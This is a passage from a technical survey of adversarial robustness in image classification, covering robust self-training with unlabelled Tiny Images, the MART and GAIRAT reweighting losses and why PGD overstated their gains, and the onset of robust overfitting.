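clean error  = Q( μ·θ / (σ‖θ‖) )
robust error = Q( μ·θ / (σ‖θ‖)  −  ε‖θ‖₁ / (σ‖θ‖) )
```

The first fraction is the classifier's margin, which is the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The second is the part of that margin that the attacker can remove.

Carmon and colleagues scale the model so that ‖μ‖² = d and σ = (n0·d)^(1/4), where n0 is roughly the number of labels needed for modest accuracy. For ε below 1/2 and a large enough ratio d/n0, they show that

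- n0 labelled examples bring the expected clean error to 1/3 or less;
- 4ε²·√(n0·d) labelled examples bring the expected robust error to 0.1% or less;
- with ε²·√(n0·d) / (8 log d) labelled examples or fewer, no learning method has an expected robust error much below 1/2.

The last result restates a theorem of Schmidt's group for the new scaling. It averages over a random choice of μ and applies to every method, including non-linear methods and those with unlimited computing power. An error of 1/2 is useless, since always predicting "positive" achieves it.

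Take n0 = 100, d = 10^10 and ε = 0.4. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1,000, while a typical entry of μ has size 1, so each input value taken alone is almost pure noise. Over ten billion values the signal adds up, and a classifier that knew μ would have a margin of 100 standard deviations. The attack adds up too and can remove as many as 40. The table sets the guarantees beside what the exact formulas give:

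| Training data | Guarantee | Margin | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled | clean error at most 1/3 | 1.0 | 16% | about 100% |
| 870 labelled | no method gets robust error much below 1/2 | 2.9 | 0.2% | about 100% |
| 640,000 labelled | robust error at most 0.1% | 62 | about 0 | about 0 |

With 870 labels, the averaging classifier is right on 99.8% of unaltered inputs but wrong on practically all attacked ones. Its small margin is more than enough to withstand noise, but the attacker can reduce it by about 32 standard deviations.

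The proof of the lower bound shows why a better learning method would not help. Suppose the entries of μ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. After 870 examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is still close to zero everywhere, with a typical entry of about 0.03 and the largest of the ten billion about 0.2. An attacker allowed to change each value by 0.4 can subtract this estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier gets half of the inputs wrong. The attacker needs only one perturbation per class and doesn't have to know which classifier it is attacking.

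The example needs a very large d because the lower bound is weak in low dimensions. At d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is below n0 for every choice of n0, so it establishes no gap. The gap also depends on the distribution. In a second model, where every input value is +1 or −1, rounding the attacked values back to ±1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so robustness requires no extra data. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer helped on the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

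The evidence that real images behave like the Gaussian model is therefore experimental. Schmidt's group trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and found that the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without one. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

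### Why unlabelled examples are enough

The learner in the Gaussian model needs many examples to average away the noise in its estimate of μ. Labels only tell it which sign to give each example before averaging, and a mediocre classifier can supply most of those signs. Carmon and colleagues prove that with n0 labelled examples and

```
288 · ε² · √(n0·d)
```

unlabelled ones, self-training brings the expected robust error to 0.1% or less. (This theorem, too, requires ε²·√(d/n0) to exceed a constant, whose value they leave unspecified.) In the example above, that means 100 labels and about 46 million unlabelled examples.

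The procedure averages the 100 labelled examples into an intermediate classifier, uses that classifier to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled example, and averages the unlabelled examples with their pseudo-labels. The result is

```
θ_final = γ·μ + averaged noise

with  γ = (share of correct pseudo-labels) − (share of wrong ones)
```

A wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ instead of +μ, which shortens the signal without changing its direction, and a linear classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights. Because the intermediate classifier is wrong at most about a third of the time, γ is at least 1/6 with high probability. The noise is harder to handle because the pseudo-labels depend on it, but this dependence is only along the direction of the intermediate classifier. In the other d − 1 directions, the signs are independent of the noise, so the noise averages out,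 and a crude bound covers the remaining direction. As the number of unlabelled examples grows, the angle between θ_final and μ shrinks towards a value too small to matter, and the formula for the robust error then gives the result.

Most of the 46 million comes from loose constants in the proof. In the example, the intermediate classifier is right 84% of the time, so γ is about 0.68. Under the exact formulas, roughly 1.4 million unlabelled examples would then do as well as 640,000 labelled ones. Getting 16% of the pseudo-labels wrong therefore about doubles the data needed.

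If only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples belongs to either class and the rest are noise, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α². When half are noise, the guarantee requires 184 million unlabelled examples instead of 46 million.

Self-training is easier in this model because the vector μ is the best set of weights both with and without an attack. A sufficiently accurate linear classifier is therefore automatically robust. Nobody knows whether that holds for images, and ordinary image classifiers with 96% clean accuracy have no robustness.

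### The algorithm and the 500,000 images

For neural networks, the method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way, without an attack.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to each unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network on both sets together with a robust loss, giving each unlabelled image a weight w relative to a labelled one.

Standard self-training uses the same training method in steps 1 and 3. Here step 1 uses ordinary training and aims only for accuracy, because the first network never has to withstand an attack. On CIFAR-10, that network was a WRN-28-10 with 96.0% clean accuracy. The final network had the same architecture and was trained with the TRADES loss at β = 6. Half of every batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images, which amounts to w = 0.1 because the new set is ten times as large as CIFAR-10.

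The TRADES penalty needs no labels, so it can be applied to the new images without pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues tried this and got 56.5% robust accuracy, against 62.5% with pseudo-labels. They suggest that a network in robust training never becomes accurate enough for its own changing predictions to be good targets, while the pseudo-labels are fixed and mostly right.

The new images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its creators built by typing keywords into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Most of the other images show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords are unreliable, so Carmon's group trained another classifier to pick suitable ones:

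- Its training data were the CIFAR-10 training set plus a million random Tiny Images whose keywords don't occur in CIFAR-10. The million images formed an eleventh class, "not CIFAR-10".
- It told CIFAR-10 images from other Tiny Images with 93.8% accuracy.
- The group removed every image within an l_2 distance of 2000/255 (about 7.8) of a CIFAR-10 test image, to keep near-copies of the test set out of training. About 65.8 million candidates remained.
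- For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to it most confidently.

Many of the images selected as "frogs" or "deer" show neither animal. The group estimates that 90 to 95% of the images are relevant. They chose not to refine the selection further, partly because unlabelled data in other applications would also be imperfect.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

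Carmon and colleagues tuned a PGD attack specifically against their own network, with 40 steps and five random restarts, and also ran the older versions of PGD. The robust accuracies below are the lowest they found for each network:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial pre-training (Hendrycks) | 87.1% | 57.4% |
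| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training, same images | 96.4% | 0% |

The first row varied by only 0.1 points across three training runs. The gain did not appear under the Carlini-Wagner attack, run on 1,000 test images, where TRADES kept 65.0% accuracy and robust self-training 64.9%. But that attack leaves TRADES with accuracy almost ten points higher than PGD does, so it is weak evidence of which network is more robust. AutoAttack is a better test, and on RobustBench the self-trained network has 59.53% robust accuracy against 53.08% for TRADES, a lead of about six and a half points, only slightly less than the earlier seven.

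The released TRADES network is a slightly larger WRN-34-10 from another group, so Carmon and colleagues also trained their own control, a WRN-28-10 with the original TRADES settings and no extra images. Its robust accuracy fell towards the end of training, and its best checkpoint reached 54.1% under their attack. The network trained with the extra images scored 8.4 points higher, and its robust accuracy did not fall late in training.

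CIFAR-10 has no spare labels, so it can't show how much the pseudo-labels lose compared with real ones. SVHN can. It comes with about 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra, somewhat easier ones, all labelled. Carmon's group removed the labels from the extra images, restored them by self-training, and compared the result with training on the real labels. The radius is 4/255 and the network a WRN-16-8:

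| SVHN training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled + 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the images themselves. However, the pseudo-labels were unusually accurate, with only 1.6% wrong, and every extra image was relevant. The smaller radius was also a practical choice, because training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results, and the attack was still lowering accuracy after 1,000 steps.

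### Certified accuracy

Carmon and colleagues also tested the idea with randomized smoothing, a method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) that gives lower bounds on robust accuracy rather than upper bounds. It classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and outputs the most common class. If that class wins with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation of l_2 length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.96, the guaranteed radius is about 0.44. They estimated p from 10,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance that a given guarantee is wrong.

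To prepare a network for this, they replaced the attack inside the TRADES penalty with random noise, a technique called stability training. An l_2 ball of radius 0.435 contains the l_∞ ball of radius 2/255, so a certificate for the first also covers the second. At that l_∞ radius, the extra images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. An earlier certified defence that combined several networks had reached 63.6% certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 64.1%. On SVHN, the extra images raised certified accuracy at the same radius from 65.0% to 69.7%, compared with 70.0% when their true labels were used.

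The radius is a quarter of the usual 8/255, so these numbers are not comparable with the PGD results. But gradient masking cannot produce a certificate, so the gain of about five points on both datasets is good evidence that the extra images make networks more stable rather than just harder to attack.

### What the gain depends on

To test how much the relevance of the unlabelled images matters, Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their 500,000 images with random Tiny Images and trained a small WRN-40-2 on each mixture. Robustness rose with the share of relevant images. With 80% relevant images, the gain was close to that with only relevant images, and with 50% it was still noticeable. Completely irrelevant images gave almost no gain in adversarial training but did no harm. Stability training was more sensitive, and its certified accuracy fell below the baseline when 20% or fewer of the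 images were relevant.

Adding about 100,000 unlabelled images gave half the gain of adding 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns. With 40,000, the network did worse than TRADES trained without any, probably because the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for so few extra images. They therefore decline to extrapolate the trend, and Tiny Images does not contain many more relevant images for testing it. Later work tuned both the amount of unlabelled data and its share of each batch, and achieved further gains.

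The method matched TRADES trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels while using only 8,000 of them and adding the rest of the training images to the unlabelled pool. With 2,000 labels, it came within two points. However, the selection classifier was trained on all 50,000 labels, so these experiments used more label information than the 8,000 or 2,000 labels alone provided.

Augmentation alters training images to get more out of a small dataset. Cutout blanks out a random square, and AutoAugment applies combinations of distortions and colour changes found by a search. Both improve clean accuracy in ordinary training. In TRADES training on the original 50,000 images, Cutout raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2%, while AutoAugment made almost no difference (47.4%). All three runs had the late decline described above, so they are not a fair test of augmentation with early stopping. Early stopping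 alone had given 54.1%.

### Concurrent work and adversarial pre-training

Three other groups had the same idea in 2019. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) is the closest match. It proves a similar theorem for the Gaussian model, in which a single labelled example plus on the order of ε²·√d unlabelled ones is enough. Its best algorithm, UAT++, also trains on fixed pseudo-labels, but it applies the standard adversarial loss to them and adds the KL penalty.

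Their clearest experiment uses CIFAR-10. With only 4,000 labelled images, the best existing method reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 more CIFAR-10 images without labels raised this to 54.1%, and adding the same images with their labels gave 55.5%. When the 32,000 images came from Tiny Images instead, the result was 48.6%, so images from a slightly different source helped noticeably less.

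Uesato and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the pseudo-labels. When half the labels were randomly wrong, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points and remained well above that of training without the unlabelled images. They argue that this is because boundary error dominates in the split of robust error that underlies TRADES. On this view, the network mainly has to learn to keep its prediction constant within the ball, and it can still learn this from images with wrong labels.

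Their headline result is weaker than it first appears. They evaluated networks with MultiTargeted, an attack that tries every wrong class in turn, and reported a gain of almost four points over TRADES:

| Network | New images | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, depth 34 | none | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++, depth 34 | 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
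| UAT++, depth 34 | 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++, depth 34 | 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++, depth 106 | 200,000 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

The TRADES figure is slightly below the 53.07% in Zhang's public table, probably because that table uses a radius of 0.031. At a depth of 34, the extra images add five points under the 20-step attack but only 0.8 under MultiTargeted. The rest of the gain appears with a network three times as deep, and there is no TRADES network of that depth to compare it with. The extra images may make the greater depth useful, since the smaller network could no longer fit the enlarged training set, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

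Carmon's network, with a depth of 28, kept most of its lead under AutoAttack. The two methods use different losses, batch sizes and images, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much here. Image selection probably plays a part. Uesato's group kept images whose search keywords matched a CIFAR-10 class, then ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which had not been trained on examples of images to reject. After the keyword filter, a million "dogs" remained but only about 50,000 "deer" and 50,000 "frogs", so a set of 500,000 had to include poor matches and even duplicates. The group attributes the drop in the fourth row to such images.

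The other two groups did not add new images to CIFAR-10. Zhai and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), split the robust error into a part that needs labels and a part that doesn't. For the Gaussian model, they use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. Their training method uses the network's current predictions as labels at every step. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with some labels removed, and with the unlabelled test images added to the training set. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019) replace pseudo-labels with soft labels that depend on the adversarial loss. They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with some labels removed. According to Carmon and colleagues, neither group improved on the best robust accuracy of the time.

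In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) had instead used extra labelled data. They trained a network adversarially on ImageNet and then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The second stage starts from features that are already fairly robust, and the classes of the two datasets need not match. The network's 57.4% in the CIFAR-10 table above is two points higher than TRADES but five points lower than robust self-training, which used fewer images and no new labels. Its 52.9% under an attack with a thousand restarts was measured on only 1,000 test images, so the sampling error of about 1.6 points is too large to rank it against TRADES.

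### Outside information in the selected images

Robust self-training adds no hand-made labels, but its comparison with TRADES still involves different training sets, and the added images are not a random sample of the web. The classifier that selected them learned the ten classes from CIFAR-10's own labels. Only the keywords that defined the eleventh class and the pool of images came from outside CIFAR-10. The pool matters more because CIFAR-10 was itself drawn from Tiny Images, so the new images come from the same search engines and were resized in the same way. Someone who wants a robust classifier for medical scans or road signs will rarely have the collection from which the training set was drawn, and Uesato's 5.5-point loss with Tiny Images suggests that even a closely related source is worse than the dataset itself.

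Test images could also enter the training data through such a pool. In a first version of their work, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies of test images, and robust accuracies were 0.5 to 2 points higher than after they also removed near-copies. Carmon's distance filter guards against this. However, Carmon's group decided when to stop training the selection classifier partly by its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The test images therefore had a slight influence on which training images were chosen, though hardly enough to explain a gain of seven points.

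Ordinary self-training with the new images raised clean accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.4%. If the images had added much information about the test set or the classes, ordinary training should have improved more. They helped almost exclusively with robustness, as the Gaussian model would suggest. A fair comparison of losses must still separate networks trained with these images from networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

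The unlabelled images came from Tiny Images, a collection that its creators withdrew in 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane documented racist and misogynistic slurs among its keywords and offensive pictures among its images. The creators asked other researchers to stop using it and to delete their copies. Carmon's group had already released its 500,000 selected images as a separate file, which many later robustness papers used. But researchers who respect the request can't repeat the selection with a better classifier or draw a larger set from the collection. This made images from generative models a more attractive replacement.

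## Weighting training examples by difficulty in MART and GAIRAT

Unlike robust self-training, which adds images to the training set, MART and GAIRAT keep the training set unchanged and give more weight to images that are hard for the network. Their papers reported gains of several points over standard adversarial training under PGD-20. Most or all of these gains disappeared under stronger attacks, because the new losses had mainly made PGD less effective at finding adversarial examples.

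### The experiment behind MART

An adversarial example is usually defined as starting from an image that the network classifies correctly. During training, however, the network misclassifies many unaltered images, and standard adversarial training attacks those too. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether adversarial training should treat both kinds of image alike.

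They first put an eight-layer convolutional network through standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, after which it classified 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. They took the 13% that it got wrong and an equally large set that it got right. Then they retrained the same network several times, each time changing the treatment of only one of these sets, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20:

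| Change | Made to the misclassified images | Made to the correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the unaltered image | large drop | slight drop |
| Attack with one-step FGSM instead of PGD | almost no change | some drop |
| Add a KL penalty to the loss | large gain | smaller gain |

The misclassified images evidently matter out of proportion to their number, and for these images the choice of loss matters more than the strength of the attack. The experiment can't show that misclassification itself is responsible, because misclassified images are also hard, and images that the network only just classified correctly might have behaved in the same way.

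Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), an earlier method, trains on misclassified images without altering them, the treatment that did the most harm here. On RobustBench, an MMA network has 41.44% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's network, though the MMA network is much smaller.

### The MART loss

Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART) starts from a count of errors on the training images. Each image adds 1 to the count if the network misclassifies its attacked version. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, the count also goes up by 1 when the attack changes the predicted class. For a correctly classified image, a changed prediction is already counted as an error under attack, so MART doesn't count it again.

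Counts give no gradient, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with smooth terms. Here x is the original image, x' the attacked one and y the correct class:

```
MART loss =  −log p_y(x')
             −log( 1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x') )
             +λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x') ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) )
```

- The first term is the standard adversarial training loss.
- The second grows as the most probable wrong class gains probability. It is meant to widen the gap between that class and the correct one.
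- The third is the TRADES penalty for unstable predictions, multiplied by the probability that the network gives to all the wrong classes on the unaltered image.

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the weight 1 − p is 0.3, and if it gives 0.2, the weight is 0.8. Suppose the attack moves both predictions by a KL divergence of 0.2. With λ = 5, the value in the main experiments, the penalties are 5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3 and 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. TRADES with β = 6 would give both a penalty of 1.2. Because the weight is smooth, an image that the network gets right with little confidence also gets a sizeable penalty.

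MART trains against the usual ten-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss. On a ResNet-18, removing the KL penalty, its weight or both lowered accuracy under PGD-20, and so did dropping the second term. Wang and colleagues applied the weighted penalty to a random 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and robustness rose with the share. They took this as support for treating misclassified images differently, but because the images were chosen at random, the result shows only that the penalty helps.

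Their results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 include a Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which runs PGD on the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one:

| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% |
| WRN-34-10 | Standard | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
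| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| WRN-34-10 | MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% |
| WRN-28-10, 500,000 extra images | Robust self-training | 89.70% | 63.10% | not given |
| WRN-28-10, 500,000 extra images | MART | 86.30% | 65.04% | not given |

The WRN-34-10 rows use each method's best checkpoint for each attack. At the last epoch, MART's lead over TRADES under PGD-20 was four points instead of two, because TRADES lost more robustness late in training.

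MART showed none of the symptoms of gradient masking that Wang and colleagues checked for, which came from a list by Athalye and colleagues. PGD-20 was stronger than one-step FGSM, attacks with full access to the network were stronger than attacks transferred from another network, and SPSA, which uses no gradients, was no stronger than PGD.

### GAIRAT and the number of attack steps

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced GAIRAT in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, published at ICLR 2021. They measured an image's difficulty by the number of attack steps needed to change the network's prediction. They argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so the available capacity should go to images near the decision boundary. In their experiments, networks up to ResNet-50 hardly reached zero error on attacked training images in 100 epochs,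 although they easily fit unaltered ones.

The ordinary loss already gives hard images more weight, which is an objection to adding explicit weights. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − p, so an image with p = 0.2 gives a gradient 40 times as large as one with p = 0.98. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reply that adversarial training optimises the network to prevent high losses, which makes the loss a less useful measure of difficulty. They call this the blocking effect and use the step count as a separate measure.

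For each image, the training attack runs for K = 10 steps and counts the steps κ before the network first gets the image wrong. An image that is wrong from the start has κ = 0, and one that survives throughout has κ = 10. The weight is

```
ω = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2
```

With λ = 0, this gives:

| κ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

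The program then divides each weight by the total for the batch. In a batch of four images with κ of 0, 3, 7 and 10, standard adversarial training gives each image 25% of the weight, while GAIRAT gives them 50%, 49%, 0.9% and about 0.002%. The network therefore almost stops learning from an image once that image survives the whole attack. κ carries little information about an image early in training, so GAIRAT keeps all weights equal during a burn-in period, which lasted 60 of 120 epochs in the main experiment.

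The results below are medians over five runs on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. The first two rows use a WRN-32-10, and the others use a WRN-34-10. PGD+ is the attack Carmon and colleagues used, with 40 steps and five restarts.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| TRADES | 84.88% | 56.43% | 54.33% |
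| TRADES with GAIRAT weights | 86.99% | 63.32% | 56.77% |

Under a somewhat stronger version of PGD, the gain over TRADES shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4, and the gain over standard adversarial training from 5.9 to 4.3. PGD-20 accuracy on the test set also determined the best checkpoints, and the comparison of weight functions used PGD-20 as well. Both choices favour networks on which that attack happens to work badly.

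### Results under stronger attacks

The clearest case of an inflated MART result comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020). A WRN-70-16 trained with the MART loss and extra unlabelled images reached 71.08% robust accuracy under PGD-20, but only 60.63% under a combination of two Auto-PGD attacks and MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues call this an extreme case of MART's general tendency towards moderate gradient masking. Their controlled comparison found no consistent gain from MART over standard adversarial training.

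The WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues released, trained with 500,000 extra images, has 56.29% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench. Robust self-training, with the same architecture and images, has 59.53%. MART had led by 1.9 points under PGD-20 and trails by 3.2 under AutoAttack. (The released network's clean accuracy is 87.50% rather than 86.30%, so it may come from a different run than the one in the paper.)

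MART does no better without extra data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A2*, list 51.10% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-34-10 trained with MART, against 53.08% for TRADES. Several numbers in their table match earlier publications exactly, so the table is probably a compilation rather than a single controlled experiment. They also attacked a public MART ResNet-18 whose clean accuracy matches the figure in the MART paper. Under their C&W attack, its accuracy was 49.97%, almost five points lower than Wang and colleagues had reported.

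GAIRAT has an apparently better result on RobustBench. Its entry, again a WRN-28-10 with the 500,000 extra images, reaches 59.64% under AutoAttack, 0.11 points above robust self-training. That is 11 test images, and the GAIRAT result is for a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255. More importantly, the entry uses a different loss from GAIRAT:

```
−log p_y(x)  +  β · [ ω · KL for the PGD example  +  (1 − ω) · KL for the C&W example ]
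```

An image still classified correctly after ten PGD steps has ω close to 0, and GAIRAT would almost drop it from training. Here, the penalty on the C&W example gets the remaining weight, so every image has the same total weight. The step count only affects how the penalty is split between the two attacks. The 59.64% is therefore hardly evidence for giving easy images less weight.

Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, tested GAIRAT trained only on CIFAR-10. Their version of PGD, which multiplied the logits by a positive constant, reduced GAIRAT's robust accuracy from 55% to 44%. For comparison, standard adversarial training in the GAIRAT paper had a robust accuracy of 51.96% under ordinary PGD-20 at its best checkpoint and 46.73% at its last.

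Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their paper, where a C&W attack reduced the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18 to around 40%, eliminating GAIRAT's advantage. They attribute this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and argue that no one should expect training against one attack to protect against all others. But PGD, C&W and AutoAttack all search the same l_∞ ball, and a network that is robust in that ball withstands all of them, so their defence is not fair here, as it would be if the attacks made different kinds of changes. Mądry's network was also trained only on PGD examples, yet its accuracy is just three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

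### How the loss misleads PGD

PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If z_k is the logit of class k, that gradient is

```
∇L = Σ over k ≠ y of  p_k · ∇( z_k − z_y )
```

The attack pushes the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. If the network spreads its probability widely, most of the push is towards classes with little chance of overtaking the correct one. An efficient attack would instead concentrate on the wrong class that is easiest to reach.

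Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a logit of 1, the runner-up 0.8 and the other eight 0. The runner-up then supplies only 22% of the pull. The table compares two changes that an attack might make:

| Change to the logits | Loss | Loss with logits × 10 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 0.13 | correct |
| The eight low logits rise by 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.17 | correct |
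| The runner-up rises by 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.97 | wrong |

If both changes are possible within the ball, PGD moves toward the one that raises the loss to 1.90, and the attack fails. With the logits multiplied by 10, the runner-up accounts for 99.7% of the pull, and the change that fools the network has by far the highest loss. The network is equally fragile with either set of logits. This is the opposite of the masking by very large logits described at the start. The gradient here is not zero, so more steps of the same attack may not help, but attacks that compare the correct logit with one rival at a time avoid the problem.

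Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found that reweighting makes logits flatter. They trained PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and measured the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one on attacked training images. Under standard adversarial training, the gaps formed two groups, one close to zero and one much larger. Under the reweighting methods, including MART and GAIRAT, nearly all the gaps were close to zero. Reweighting had narrowed the gaps of easy images without widening those of hard ones. Almost all the reweighted networks beat standard adversarial training under PGD, but all did worse under the strongest attack in AutoAttack.

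Robustness depends on the size of the gap relative to how fast the logits can change within the ball. A small gap alone does not make a network fragile, since dividing all logits by 10 shrinks every gap and changes no decision. Kanai and colleagues prove that an image is safe if its gap is at least (L_k + L_y)·ε, where L_y limits how fast the correct logit can change per unit of l_∞ distance and L_k is the largest such limit for any class. These networks are less robust, as their lower accuracy under AutoAttack shows, and their flat logits explain why PGD overestimates their robustness.

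In GAIRAT, the flattening follows from the weights, because an image that survives ten attack steps has almost no influence on training. In MART, the second term of the loss may contribute. Suppose an attacked image has a probability of 0.3 for the correct class. If one wrong class has 0.6 and another 0.1, the term is −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92. If both have 0.35, it is −log 0.65 ≈ 0.43. The network can therefore lower its loss without becoming more accurate by spreading probability over the wrong classes, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is least useful to an attacker when probability is spread this way.

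### Repairs and later uses

Kanai and colleagues keep the idea of singling out hard images but give them a different loss instead of a larger weight. When the gap between logits is small, their method, SOVR, switches from cross-entropy to

```
−z_y + Σ over all k of  log( 1 + exp(z_k) )
```

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, while the new loss pushes the correct logit up and every wrong logit down separately. Kanai and colleagues analysed a simplified problem in which training moves the logits of one image directly. With K classes, weight w and training time t, the gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones eventually grows like log(K·w·t) under cross-entropy and like 2·log(w·t) under the new loss. Multiplying the cross-entropy weight by ten adds only about 2.3 to the gap, the same as training ten times as long, which helps explain why reweighting achieved so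 little.

The theorem alone doesn't establish greater robustness, because doubling all the logits would also double the gap. SOVR also outperformed standard adversarial training, MART, GAIRAT and MMA under AutoAttack, which is better evidence because AutoAttack's second attack is unaffected by the scale of the logits. SOVR worked best when combined with TRADES.

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) uses the distinction between easy and hard images to study fast adversarial training, in which the attacks take less computation. It extends MART's two groups of images to five, based on whether the network classifies an image correctly before the attack and what effect the attack has, and tracks the size of each group over the epochs.

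MART remains a common baseline. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) add their own method to MART and three others. The method gives every class a second, "dummy" class for attacked images that are hard to fit, and converts dummy predictions back to the original classes at test time. They report that this improves both clean and robust accuracy. Because the conversion happens outside the network, a fair test needs an adaptive attack that accounts for it.

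Their preliminary experiment bears more directly on reweighting. They trained ResNet-18s with standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and a fourth method, and attacked each with ten-step PGD. On more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed, and up to 40% of the attacked images fooled all four. Even under an attack that overstates MART's robustness, its extra weight on hard images changed the outcome for relatively few test images.

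## Early stopping and weight perturbation against overfitting

TRADES, MART and GAIRAT all change the loss. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a simpler change, stopping standard adversarial training at the right time, improves robustness about as much. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls by several points, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They named this robust overfitting. Two months later, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, proposed a method (AWP) that makes this fall much smaller as training continues. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, AWP added 1.4 to 3.1 points under AutoAttack.

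### The fall after the first learning-rate drop

In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely hurts. A network can fit its training set perfectly and still keep improving on test images, so people usually train until the loss stops falling.

Rice and colleagues followed the same practice with standard adversarial training. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 jumped to 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 and then fell to 48.6%. Clean accuracy rose slightly between those two points, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

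The same thing happened on every dataset tested. The table shows robust accuracy, converted from the paper's error rates. "Best" is the highest value at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

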